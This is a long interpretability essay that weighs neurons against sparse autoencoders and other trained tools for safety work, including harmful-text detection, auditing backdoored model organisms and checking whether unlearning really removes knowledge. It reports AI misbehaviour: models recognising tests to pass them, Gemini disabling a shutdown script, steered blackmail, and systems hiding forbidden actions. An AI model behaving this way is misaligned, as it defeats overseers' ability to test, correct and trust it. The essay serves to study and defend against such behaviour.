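The failure of the logit lens is also compatible with a basis that is fixed through most of the model, because the lens compares an intermediate layer with the last one. If layers 12 to 28 shared one basis and the last few layers used another, the lens would fail at all of layers 12 to 28. The tuned-lens results fit this explanation fairly well, since translators worked on neighboring layers and the last layer often differed from the others.

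A researcher could measure how much of the J-lens's correction is needed by reading every neuron from layer 12 to layer 28 with the matrix for layer 20, then comparing the word lists with those from each layer's own matrix. If the lists mostly agreed, one matrix would be enough to label neurons in the middle of the model. If they diverged quickly with distance from layer 20, each label would have to specify the layer. Neurons could still be useful, but it would be harder to defend the idea that a direction has the same meaning across layers.

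### Why facts seem to have no location

The objection about facts is based on the observation that recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap cite Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Chughtai and colleagues (2024) for this. If no neuron holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a reader might learn nothing about it from a list of neurons, and there would be no obvious place to edit or remove it.

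Researchers trying to locate facts had already begun to look for groups of neurons. Chen, Dejl and Toni observe that most earlier studies used smaller models and facts about named entities, often with one-token answers. They look for clusters of neurons relevant to a given question, including questions with longer answers, in models such as Llama and Mistral.

Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed over neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several interpretable paths.

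If changing a model's answer requires changing many neurons, that by itself is weak evidence about whether those neurons are readable. Suppose "Paris" leads the next-best answer by 3 points and 30 neurons each contribute 0.2 points to that lead. Switching off any one of them lowers the lead to 2.8, so the answer stays the same. Reversing the answer requires switching off 16. This would be true whether every neuron had a clear label such as "France" or each was an unreadable mixture.

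Readable neurons can also produce a fact that none of them contains. Suppose one neuron adds 1.5 points to each French city and another adds 1.5 to each capital. Ignoring every other word and starting from equal scores:

| | Paris | Lyon | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-city neuron | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Capital-city neuron | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 69% | 15% | 15% |

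With only the French-city neuron, Paris and Lyon would be tied at 45 percent. Each neuron has a sensible label and is related to the fact, but the answer comes from their sum. If real facts work this way, there is no "capital of France" neuron, and a researcher can explain the answer without one.

### The path to "John"

The neuron that promotes "John" illustrates how much a readable path can explain. When someone asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, earlier parts of the model have to identify the book and detect that the question is about its author. By layer 28, the residual stream contains enough of this information for neuron 2760 to open its gate and raise the score for "John".

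A question about the password-cracking tool reaches the same neuron by a different path. Neuron 2760 therefore contributes the name "John", which is part of both facts, but stores neither fact itself. The link between the name and the Gospel or the software must lie in the connections that lead to the neuron. A list of the words that neurons promote would show "John" at the end of both paths but could easily miss how the paths differ.

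The shared neuron also makes editing difficult. Switching it off to remove the fact about John the Ripper would also weaken the model's support for "John" in the Gospel question. Removing only the software fact would require changing the earlier neurons that respond to the software, or their connections to neuron 2760. The earlier neurons presumably help with other questions about hacking tools.

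The early part of a path can look much more concentrated than the end. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced one vector, its hidden state at "Germany", with one taken at "France". The answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris". Across 12 models, such swaps had a median accuracy of 55 percent when the vector came from the same model. When it came from a different model and was rotated and rescaled, the median accuracy was 41 percent.

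So in many cases one vector at one position carries enough information about the subject to determine the answer, however many neurons helped to write it. This could be somewhat encouraging for dictionary researchers, because a dictionary describes the vector after all the contributions have been added up. But the vector for "France" contains all the information about France that the model has available at that point, so the experiment does not show that a single dictionary feature could determine the answer. The swaps also failed often enough that other positions and layers probably matter.

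Cheng and colleagues also found that a vector from another model could recover 18 percent of the facts that a model stored but failed to recall. They infer that recall can fail because the representation is ineffective, even though the knowledge is still in the weights. This limits what we can conclude from the number of neurons it takes to make a model err. That number measures how hard it is to block the usual paths to an answer, and the fact may survive elsewhere.

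### Whether the useful unit is a group

Tigges and colleagues named an outcome that would have counted against neurons. If single neurons rarely had identifiable roles, they wrote, the meaningful units would be clusters of neurons, or directions and curved surfaces in the space of activations. Shone and Dunlap's finding falls between this outcome and one neuron per fact, because the individual neurons have recognizable meanings but the fact is spread over a group of them.

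This is a good answer to the claim that distributed facts are unreadable, provided that "related to the fact" is a demanding standard, which it might not be. For a question about the capital of France, labels such as "Europe", "city", "government", "language" and "travel" all sound related, and a neuron that merely responds to geography would pass. A fair test would mix the neurons behind one fact with those behind a similar fact, such as the capital of Spain, and ask a judge who doesn't know which neurons came from which fact to sort them by label. The judge shouldn't be able to sort neurons for "Europe" and "city", since they fit both facts. But if the judge couldn't sort any of the neurons, the labels would describe the topic without explaining why the model answered "Paris".

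It answers the worry about editing less well, since Shone and Dunlap's own results confirm that one neuron is seldom enough. Readable labels could still help an editor predict which other facts a change would damage. In the two-neuron example, an editor could see from the label that weakening the French-city neuron might also damage the fact about Lyon.

Dictionaries may still give shorter explanations. The 257 neurons that mattered most for the Dallas question make a long list, even if every label is accurate. A dictionary with one feature for "Texas" could replace a group of neurons with one entry, and a cross-layer transcoder could do so across many layers. That would be a better explanation if the feature captured what the group does.

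Dictionary explanations also come in groups. Anthropic's researchers had to combine features into a "Texas" group by hand, just as Arora and colleagues did with neurons. An approximately fixed basis would make grouping easier, because neurons in different layers that add the same concept could go under one heading. The group would also consist of neurons the model actually uses, so a researcher who doubted the heading could check each one.

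## Neurons against trained tools in safety work

A safety team may care more about which units catch a harmful message or expose a hidden behavior than about which describe a model most faithfully. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap test neurons on four tasks: detecting harmful text, steering, auditing finetuned models, and checking whether a model has really forgotten hazardous knowledge. Dictionaries are an alternative for each task, and so are methods much simpler than neurons or dictionaries.

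### Detecting harmful text

Most detectors that use a model's internal activations need training. An SAE needs a trained dictionary, and a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, needs texts labeled as harmful or harmless. Shone and Dunlap wanted detectors that need neither a dictionary nor labeled texts.

Their neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually trailed trained classifiers. The main ranking doesn't include SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an SAE feature chosen the same way would have done better or worse.

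Beating keyword search is a modest but real achievement. The word "kill" appears both in threats and in instructions for stopping a computer process, and a keyword filter treats the two alike. A neuron can respond to only one of them, though *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that it relies on information already in the residual stream.

Trained classifiers have an advantage that follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. A linear probe multiplies the residual stream $r$ by a learned vector $p$. Since $r$ contains the output of every earlier neuron, the probe's score is

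$$p \cdot r = p \cdot r_{\text{other}} + \sum_j h_j\,(p \cdot w_j)$$

where $r_{\text{other}}$ is the token's starting vector plus everything that attention has added. So a probe already uses neurons, and training it sets a weight $p \cdot w_j$ on each of them. Some of these weights can be negative. A probe for hacking tools could count the "John" neuron as evidence and subtract something when neurons for scripture fire. Someone who selects a few neurons by their labels has to get by without that correction.

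The same sum can explain a probe, because it shows which neurons raised the score on a given text. *From Detection to Refusal* does something close to this with the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream associated with a model declining a request. For each neuron, it averages what the neuron writes over the $T$ tokens of a response,

$$o_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{j,t}\,w_j$$

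and projects the result onto the refusal direction. Neurons with large positive projections count as safety neurons. A neuron whose output vector points away from refusal can still qualify if its activations are negative, which is correct, since it then pushes the model towards refusing. But a neuron that adds its vector on half of the tokens and subtracts it on the other half would average out to nothing, however much it mattered at each step.

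Dictionaries have a weak record at detection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods on two Gemma-2 models, at two layers of each, using 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The test set also included hard cases, which were texts that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept such as John the Ripper, a hard case would be a passage about the Gospel of John, and the "John" neuron would presumably give a false positive.

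Difference-in-means was one of the best detectors and one of the simplest. It takes the average activation vector on texts that express the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. It then scores a text by how far its activations point along the resulting direction. SAEs were not competitive. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the labels rather than the features.

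*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes built on SAE features in conditions where a dictionary ought to help most: very few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. These probes beat ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not reliably improve performance.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar disappointment in March 2025, when SAE features did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

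Even Goodfire, where Cammarata and others argue for studying neurons, used probes to monitor for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, which the probes detect in real time.

Neurons and features both give a score for each token, so using either as a detector also requires a rule for turning those scores into a verdict on a whole text. Wu and colleagues used the highest score in the text. Under that rule, a neuron that wrongly fires on one token in 10,000 would flag nearly 10 percent of harmless 1,000-token documents, if the errors were independent. A detector that performs well on short chat messages could therefore be useless on long transcripts.

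For detection, the evidence favors probes and difference-in-means over both neurons and dictionaries whenever labeled examples are available, which they usually are. Wu and colleagues had a language model write theirs for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 examples cost under a cent. When labels are this cheap, a detector that needs none is much less appealing. Neurons could still be useful for a quick first search, or for a harm so unfamiliar that nobody can write realistic examples of it.

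### Steering

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do, even though trained steering vectors are adjusted for the specific task and neurons' vectors were learned in pretraining to predict text. Neurons compared less well with trained methods on detection.

"About as well as trained methods" refers to steering scores in *AxBench*, where a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which heavily penalizes a low one. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that expresses the concept perfectly but gets a 0 for fluency scores 0. The penalty matters because it is easy to force a concept into a response by steering so hard that the text becomes incoherent.

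By that measure, plain prompting beat every other method, and finetuning came second. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means. Among methods that worked on the model's internal representations, only a vector that Wu and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering was competitive with prompting and finetuning. So even if neurons matched a typical trained vector, they would still fall well short of a good prompt.

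Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) observe in *Steering LLMs?* that comparing steering with prompting is slightly unfair to steering, since developers trained these models to follow instructions. Prompting also can't replace steering in every case, because a researcher who wants to know whether an internal representation causes a behavior has to change that representation.

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that the benchmark understated SAEs' performance. They relabeled the features of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag whose posts it identified most accurately. They then dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. Steering with these features performed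 nearly as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, but worse than prompting.

This is good evidence that many SAE features can steer a model. It is weaker evidence that an SAE will help someone with a particular behavior in mind, because the pipeline selects features that steer before identifying what each one does. The pipeline also relies on labeled data, which a dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary. The lesson about selection applies to neurons as well. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by both their inputs and their effects, much as Shone and Dunlap chose neurons.

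Choosing well is hard because units that look alike can have different effects. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example from one of Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. Two features fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When the model answers a question about the color of grass, inhibiting one of them changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect. The second feature connects to later features for the numerical color codes used in web design, and inhibiting it does change the answer when the question asks for the hex value of green.

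Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored where it placed the right one, from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

| What the ranking model saw for each feature | Average position |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
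| The same, plus the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating texts alone, the ranking was barely better than chance. Even with all the available information, the right feature in a group of five would rank 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. Ten groups is a small sample, and the groups were hard by design. Still, the result suggests that reading descriptions of units is a poor way to choose which ones to steer with.

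In a more worrying example, several features related to desperation looked alike, but only one was connected to later features for acting on desperation. Amplifying that one made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a scenario where it would otherwise recognize a test and refuse. None of the other features had this effect.

Neurons should have the same problem, because a neuron's effect also depends on which later units read its output. Goel and colleagues expect their approach to extend to anything that writes a vector to the residual stream. The J-lens may already capture some of what they are looking for, but it averages over contexts, and the two "green" features differ mainly in the contexts where they matter.

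The effect of steering can also depend on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, added together, steer for an unrelated one. He built these vectors on purpose, so they aren't evidence that ordinary neurons behave this way, but they show that a successful steering experiment at one strength can't establish what a vector means in general. A sensible precaution for researchers working with neurons is to stay within the range of activations that the neuron reaches on real text.

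The evidence favors prompting for ordinary control of a model. When a task requires a steering vector, neurons have worked well enough that steering alone is a poor reason to train a dictionary. *Do we need sparsity afterall* also supports this view, but it reports only about 20 hours of exploratory work on one small model.

### Why a neuron keeps its place after finetuning

Auditors often have both a base model and a version of it that somebody has trained further. Neurons are unusually well suited to comparing the two, because neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the base model is still neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the further-trained version.

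The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them, along with their input weights and output vectors, doesn't change what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect similar neurons in the same place in two models trained from different random starts. Finetuning, however, starts from the base model's weights and usually changes each of them only a little, so neurons usually keep their places. To exchange two neurons, finetuning would have to turn each one's weights into the other's, and nothing in the training objective rewards that.

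With the neurons already paired, the change in an MLP layer's output splits exactly into contributions from each pair. If primes mark the finetuned model,

$$m' - m = \sum_j \Big[(h'_j - h_j)\,w_j + h'_j\,(w'_j - w_j)\Big]$$

The first part is the effect of a change in the neuron's activation, with its old output vector held fixed. The second is the effect of a change in the vector itself. If finetuning raises a neuron's activation from 1 to 4 and shifts its output vector by a tenth of its length, the first part has size 3 and the second has size 0.4, in units of the original vector's length. Most of the change in the neuron's output therefore comes from its stronger activation.

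Shone and Dunlap conclude from their finetuned models that finetuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. If this holds generally, an auditor can keep using the descriptions written for the base model's neurons and look for functions that have grown or shrunk.

Earlier research on safety training relies on the same pairing. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compares neuron activations in models with and without safety training to find "safety neurons". Copying the activations of about 5 percent of the neurons from the safety-trained model into the other restored more than 90 percent of the safety performance without affecting general ability. Safety and helpfulness depend on many of the same neurons but need different activation patterns from them. The paper offers this as an explanation for why safety training can make a model less helpful.

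In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, five percent would be about 23,000 neurons. Finding all of them is difficult. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, notes that when researchers silence one safety neuron, others can compensate. A search that silences neurons one at a time will therefore miss some safety neurons.

The pairing has another weakness, which depends on how someone did the finetuning. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. In the simplest case, applied to the down projection, it moves every neuron's output vector along one new direction $b$:

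$$w'_j = w_j + a_j\,b$$

On a given input, the neurons together then add an extra $\big(\sum_j a_j h_j\big)\,b$. This acts as a new unit spread across the whole layer. Each neuron may change only slightly, so a ranking of neurons by how much they changed could show thousands of tiny edits and obscure the new unit. Subtracting one weight matrix from the other and looking for the direction the changes share would reveal $b$ immediately, without examining individual neurons or using a dictionary.

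### Finding hidden behavior

Shone and Dunlap tested the comparison on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Theirs covered three flaws. A backdoor makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows from narrow training, as when a model trained to write insecure code starts praising dictators. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers written by another model with the trait.

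The researchers compared each neuron with its counterpart in the base model to locate the neurons behind the trained behavior, and built auditing methods that find the behavior from the weights. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviors. Working from the weights is most valuable for backdoors, since the neurons involved may do nothing unusual on text without the trigger. It also helps with subliminal learning, where an auditor would learn very little from reading the training data.

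Over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction so the model will comply with almost anything. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues ask how a user would know if whoever did this had also added a backdoor. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering with a direction that earlier Anthropic research had suggested for detecting such models, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

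Their experiment tests a repair rather than a search method, so it doesn't contradict Shone and Dunlap. It does suggest two controls for similar work on neurons: comparing the chosen neurons with random ones, and reading the model's written answers, because Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to those answers. Comparing neurons would also be hard in an abliterated model, since the legitimate edit changes the weights too and could hide the malicious one.

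Dictionaries have a solid record on emergent misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs on GPT-4o and found a small number of "misaligned persona" features, for traits such as toxicity and sarcasm, that became more active after narrow training on bad data. Other researchers then found similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finetuned on bad medical advice. One feature in the Llama model fires on prompts asking the model to play an evil character, and steering with that feature produces plans for mass destruction. Removing ten such features from a single layer made misaligned answers much rarer and left the model coherent.

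SAEs trained on pretraining text alone surfaced far fewer relevant features than SAEs trained on chat data, so the choice of training data mattered. A researcher who uses neurons doesn't have to make this choice.

Many of the misalignment features also became more active in a model finetuned on *good* medical advice, though less strongly. An auditor who saw only that a villainy feature had become more active could mistake a harmless model for a misaligned one. Comparisons of neurons before and after finetuning need the same control, a second model finetuned on similar but harmless data.

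In these studies, the persona features were already present in the original models, and narrow training strengthened them. The neuron results support much the same conclusion, that finetuning reuses existing neuron functions. The two methods are so different that they are unlikely to share the same artifacts.

Crosscoders are the dictionary method most directly comparable to matching neurons by index. A crosscoder trained on two models instead of several layers gives each feature a decoder vector for each model. If a feature's decoder vector for the base model is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the finetuned model, which makes it a natural one for an auditor to investigate.

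That reading can be wrong for the same reason that ordinary SAEs shrink their activations. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the finetuned model and 0.3 in the base model, the crosscoder feature's activation is 1, and the loss includes a penalty of 0.6 times the length of each decoder vector. The best length is then 0.7 for the finetuned model's vector and exactly 0 for the base model's. The feature looks new although both models have the concept. Minder and colleagues identified this artifact in 2025 and largely avoided it by limiting how many features can be active instead of penalizing their size. Comparing neurons can't produce this error, because it doesn't require learning a correspondence between the two models.

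The strongest competitor to neurons may be a more ambitious trained tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to turn an activation vector into a written description and another copy to rebuild the vector from that description. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines, sometimes without access to the misaligned model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

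Training the tool takes a lot of compute because it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model under study. That training rewards descriptions that allow the vector to be rebuilt, but doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so an auditor has to confirm the tool's findings by other means. Comparing neurons takes very little compute if the auditor has the base model.

The evidence does not yet favor neurons over trained tools for auditing. Researchers explained emergent misalignment with dictionaries before they did so with neurons, and in a much larger model. Natural language autoencoders have also beaten baselines in complete investigations. But there is a strong argument for trying neurons early, because comparing them takes few resources, needs no matching step and works even when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

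### Forgetting and hiding

Unlearning methods train a model to lose specific knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, while keeping its other abilities. Researchers commonly measure success with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model that has forgotten the material should do no better than guessing.

The trouble is that a low score has more than one explanation. Take a question with four options, and suppose that the neurons carrying the relevant fact add 3 points to the right one:

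| Model | From the fact's neurons | From everything else | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +3 | 0 | 87% |
| Knowledge removed | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Knowledge hidden | +3 | −3 | 25% |

The last two models get the same score, but only one has lost the fact. (A real method would probably disrupt the answer less neatly.) Someone who can see only the outputs can't tell from this score which one it is. Because the contributions of neurons are added together, someone who can read neurons has a chance of seeing that the original +3 is still there.

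Shone and Dunlap made this kind of diagnosis on publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They used neurons to work out how each family of methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts remain. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They conclude that when unlearning generalizes, it appears to work through mechanisms resembling a backdoor. The hazardous topic presumably acts as the trigger.

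The main conclusion is more credible because earlier work also reached it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reported that no technique tested could remove a significant fraction of the information. It used facts such as the years of major events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without duplicate facts or questions that test skill. Each set was divided so that learning one part would not help a model guess the other, which keeps correct guesses from being mistaken for retained information. The study of neurons adds an account of the mechanism.

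In unlearning work, researchers have mostly used SAE dictionaries to remove knowledge rather than to check whether it has been removed. They reduced knowledge of hazardous biology in two small Gemma models by suppressing a few SAE features. Setting the features' activations to zero was ineffective, so they had to make them negative. Suppressing several features at once caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing method that uses no dictionary. A 2026 method that trains a model to permanently suppress such features did better than earlier approaches on the WMDP benchmark. But suppressing a feature may only counteract a concept and leave whatever produced it intact, and a better benchmark score can't rule that out.

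A behavioral test with carefully separated facts is the best available evidence of whether knowledge is gone, because it can detect knowledge that survives in parts of the model nobody examined. Neurons are more useful for explaining a failure. If the neurons behind a fact still contribute to the right answer, the method has probably hidden the fact rather than removed it. If they no longer contribute, other neurons may still carry the fact.

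## What the argument would change in research priorities

When Shone and Dunlap published their posts, several leading interpretability teams had already moved away from seeking a complete account of how a model works, which was the goal dictionaries were meant to serve, but they hadn't turned to neurons instead. Their main complaint was that the research had helped too little with safety problems, and a better choice of units would address only part of that complaint.

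### Where effort already stood

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its decision to give up on reverse-engineering whole networks in favor of what it calls pragmatic interpretability (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Each project starts from a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well and measures progress with a proxy task, a concrete test that researchers can run on today's models. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more complicated only if those fail.

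Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the team thought they had learned little from this measure about what SAEs could do, and far more from practical tests such as their probe experiments. SAEs did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a person or place. The team cut back its SAE research because the benefits seemed too small to justify the field's level of investment, but it didn't consider the technique useless.

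Two of the team's examples show its preference for simpler methods. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misalignment because the model recognized the tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than the steering vector. In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied, and the researchers studying this behavior never had to look at its activations.

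Goodfire's withdrawal from SAEs is harder to interpret. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a chat interface, released by the company in September 2024, that let people steer Llama-3-8B with SAE features. A notice from February 2026 announces that Goodfire has retired the demo and its programming interface, but gives no reason. Companies drop demos for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that Goodfire changed its mind about SAEs.

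*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published ten days after the neuron posts, describes how the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had changed over the preceding year. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It had since moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Most of that year came before the neuron posts, so they can't have caused most of the change.

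One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes their outputs less useful for catching misbehavior. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason was a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A team doing this kind of work can use whatever unit answers the question, whereas a full decomposition requires good units for everything in the model.

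### Describing activations in plain English

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, use neither neurons nor dictionary features as their units. If $h$ is an activation vector from the residual stream, the system computes

$$d = V(h), \qquad \hat{h} = R(d)$$

where $V$, the verbalizer, writes the description $d$, and $R$, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$.

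The reconstructor keeps only the model's layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, so its activation at the last token reflects that prompt rather than the original text. A learned linear map with an offset must then convert this activation into an estimate of $h$. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when both parts began as exact copies, so they are first trained on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions.

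Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor had to identify the motivation. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the data that had instilled the motivation. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. An obvious next experiment would be to give the same task to an auditor that can read neurons.

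The method's main weakness is that its reward measures how well the vector is reconstructed, not whether the description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "cooking" whenever the model represented deception, and the reconstructor learned to turn "cooking" back into the vector for deception, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested for such private codes in artificial data where the truth was known, and found that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed them.

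Evidence from a similar system supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a decoder by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. A description can evidently identify an activation without giving a reader the information that matters.

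Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added unsupported details. Chen's remedy, Flow-NLA, models the full distribution of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1 in both cases, so the usual reward is the same for both descriptions, but a model of the full distribution can distinguish them. In tests on three families of open models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

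Studying neurons could complement natural language autoencoders. If a description suggests that a model represents its situation as a possible test, a researcher can look for the neurons that contribute to that representation and ablate them to see whether the behavior changes. Monitoring neurons also takes much less compute. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one layer across a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens, whereas the model computes its neurons' activations anyway.

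### What would follow if neurons are right, half right or wrong

Shone and Dunlap observe that most current tools use learned features, residual-stream directions or models that describe activations in words, and few use neurons. Their results are a reason to add neurons to that list. Cammarata draws a much broader conclusion, that researchers should return to "rapid normal science on the network itself", with AI agents running many experiments on its neurons and circuits. He complains that the alternative relies on increasingly sophisticated reconstruction objectives and usually ignores the original network.

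How far research should move in that direction depends on what a fair comparison between neurons and transcoders finds.

| Possible finding | What to do about transcoders | What to do about neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons explain most behavior as briefly and accurately as transcoder features | Stop training them for most models | Describe them for every new base model |
| Neurons have good labels, but ordinary text takes many more neurons than features | Train them for models that need close study | Try them first, and use them to check what the features leave out |
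| Neuron labels often miss what neurons add, or fail on unusual text | Keep them as the main tool, if their labels do better | Use them mainly to compare a model with its finetuned versions |

The second finding, which would make the case for neurons half right, best fits the present evidence. Neurons matched SAEs on the choice between singular and plural verbs, but inneratom-ai found that Gemma 3 27B needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly intact. This judgment is tentative because a transcoder held to the same limit on prediction loss might also need very many features.

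If Cammarata is right, DeepMind and Anthropic may have abandoned full decomposition too early. Nanda and colleagues cite disappointing progress by the more ambitious projects as one reason for changing course. But progress may have been disappointing partly because researchers spent several years studying imperfect approximations of networks they could have studied directly. If so, the disappointing progress is weaker evidence that full decomposition is unachievable.

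But the same team found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behavior that now matters, in which large models act in complex environments and reason at length. Clean neurons wouldn't remove that difficulty. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 100,000-token transcript would involve about 29 billion neuron activations, and good labels would make each one easier to read without reducing their number. Even a researcher at Transluce, which described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and has a stake in neurons working, said in October 2026 that neuron descriptions and circuits were still insufficient for explaining complex behaviors.

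The case also bears on how much freedom researchers should have to explore. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking researchers to give a route to impact for every project steers them away from the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should work that way, but expect that too many will. They aim to know within about two weeks whether a new direction is working. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons before he wrote his essay, so if he is right, his work would be a good example of the commenter's point.

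### Describing neurons once or training a dictionary for each model

Choi and colleagues paid about 4.6 cents per neuron to describe Llama-3.1-8B. At that price, describing the roughly 1.33 million neurons of Gemma 3 27B would cost about $61,000. Describing every feature in a dictionary of 16 million, the size OpenAI trained for GPT-4, would cost about $740,000, plus the cost of training the dictionary. Smaller dictionaries would cost less, and with either neurons or features, researchers could save most of the money by describing only the units that come up in an investigation.

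Researchers would have to describe neurons once per base model, because the descriptions usually carry over to finetuned versions but not to a model pretrained from scratch. Reusing the descriptions therefore saves the most work for a company that derives many products from one base model. Researchers should still describe a sample of neurons again after each round of finetuning to check that the old descriptions fit.

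Better tools will also make some labels obsolete. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released an improved version of the J-lens a month before the neuron posts. Replacing the word lists would be easy, since reading every output vector in Llama-3.1-8B with a new lens takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which a modern AI chip can do in seconds. Descriptions of what makes the neurons fire would take longer to redo, because they depend on passages of text.

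Dictionaries that already exist are still worth using. Nanda and colleagues advise anyone with trained cross-layer transcoders and an easy way to make attribution graphs to treat them as a standard tool. Someone studying a Gemma 3 model can download dictionaries for every layer and has little to gain from avoiding them. The choice between neurons and dictionaries matters most for a new model that has no dictionary yet, where it makes sense to try neurons first.

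### Agents that study neurons at scale

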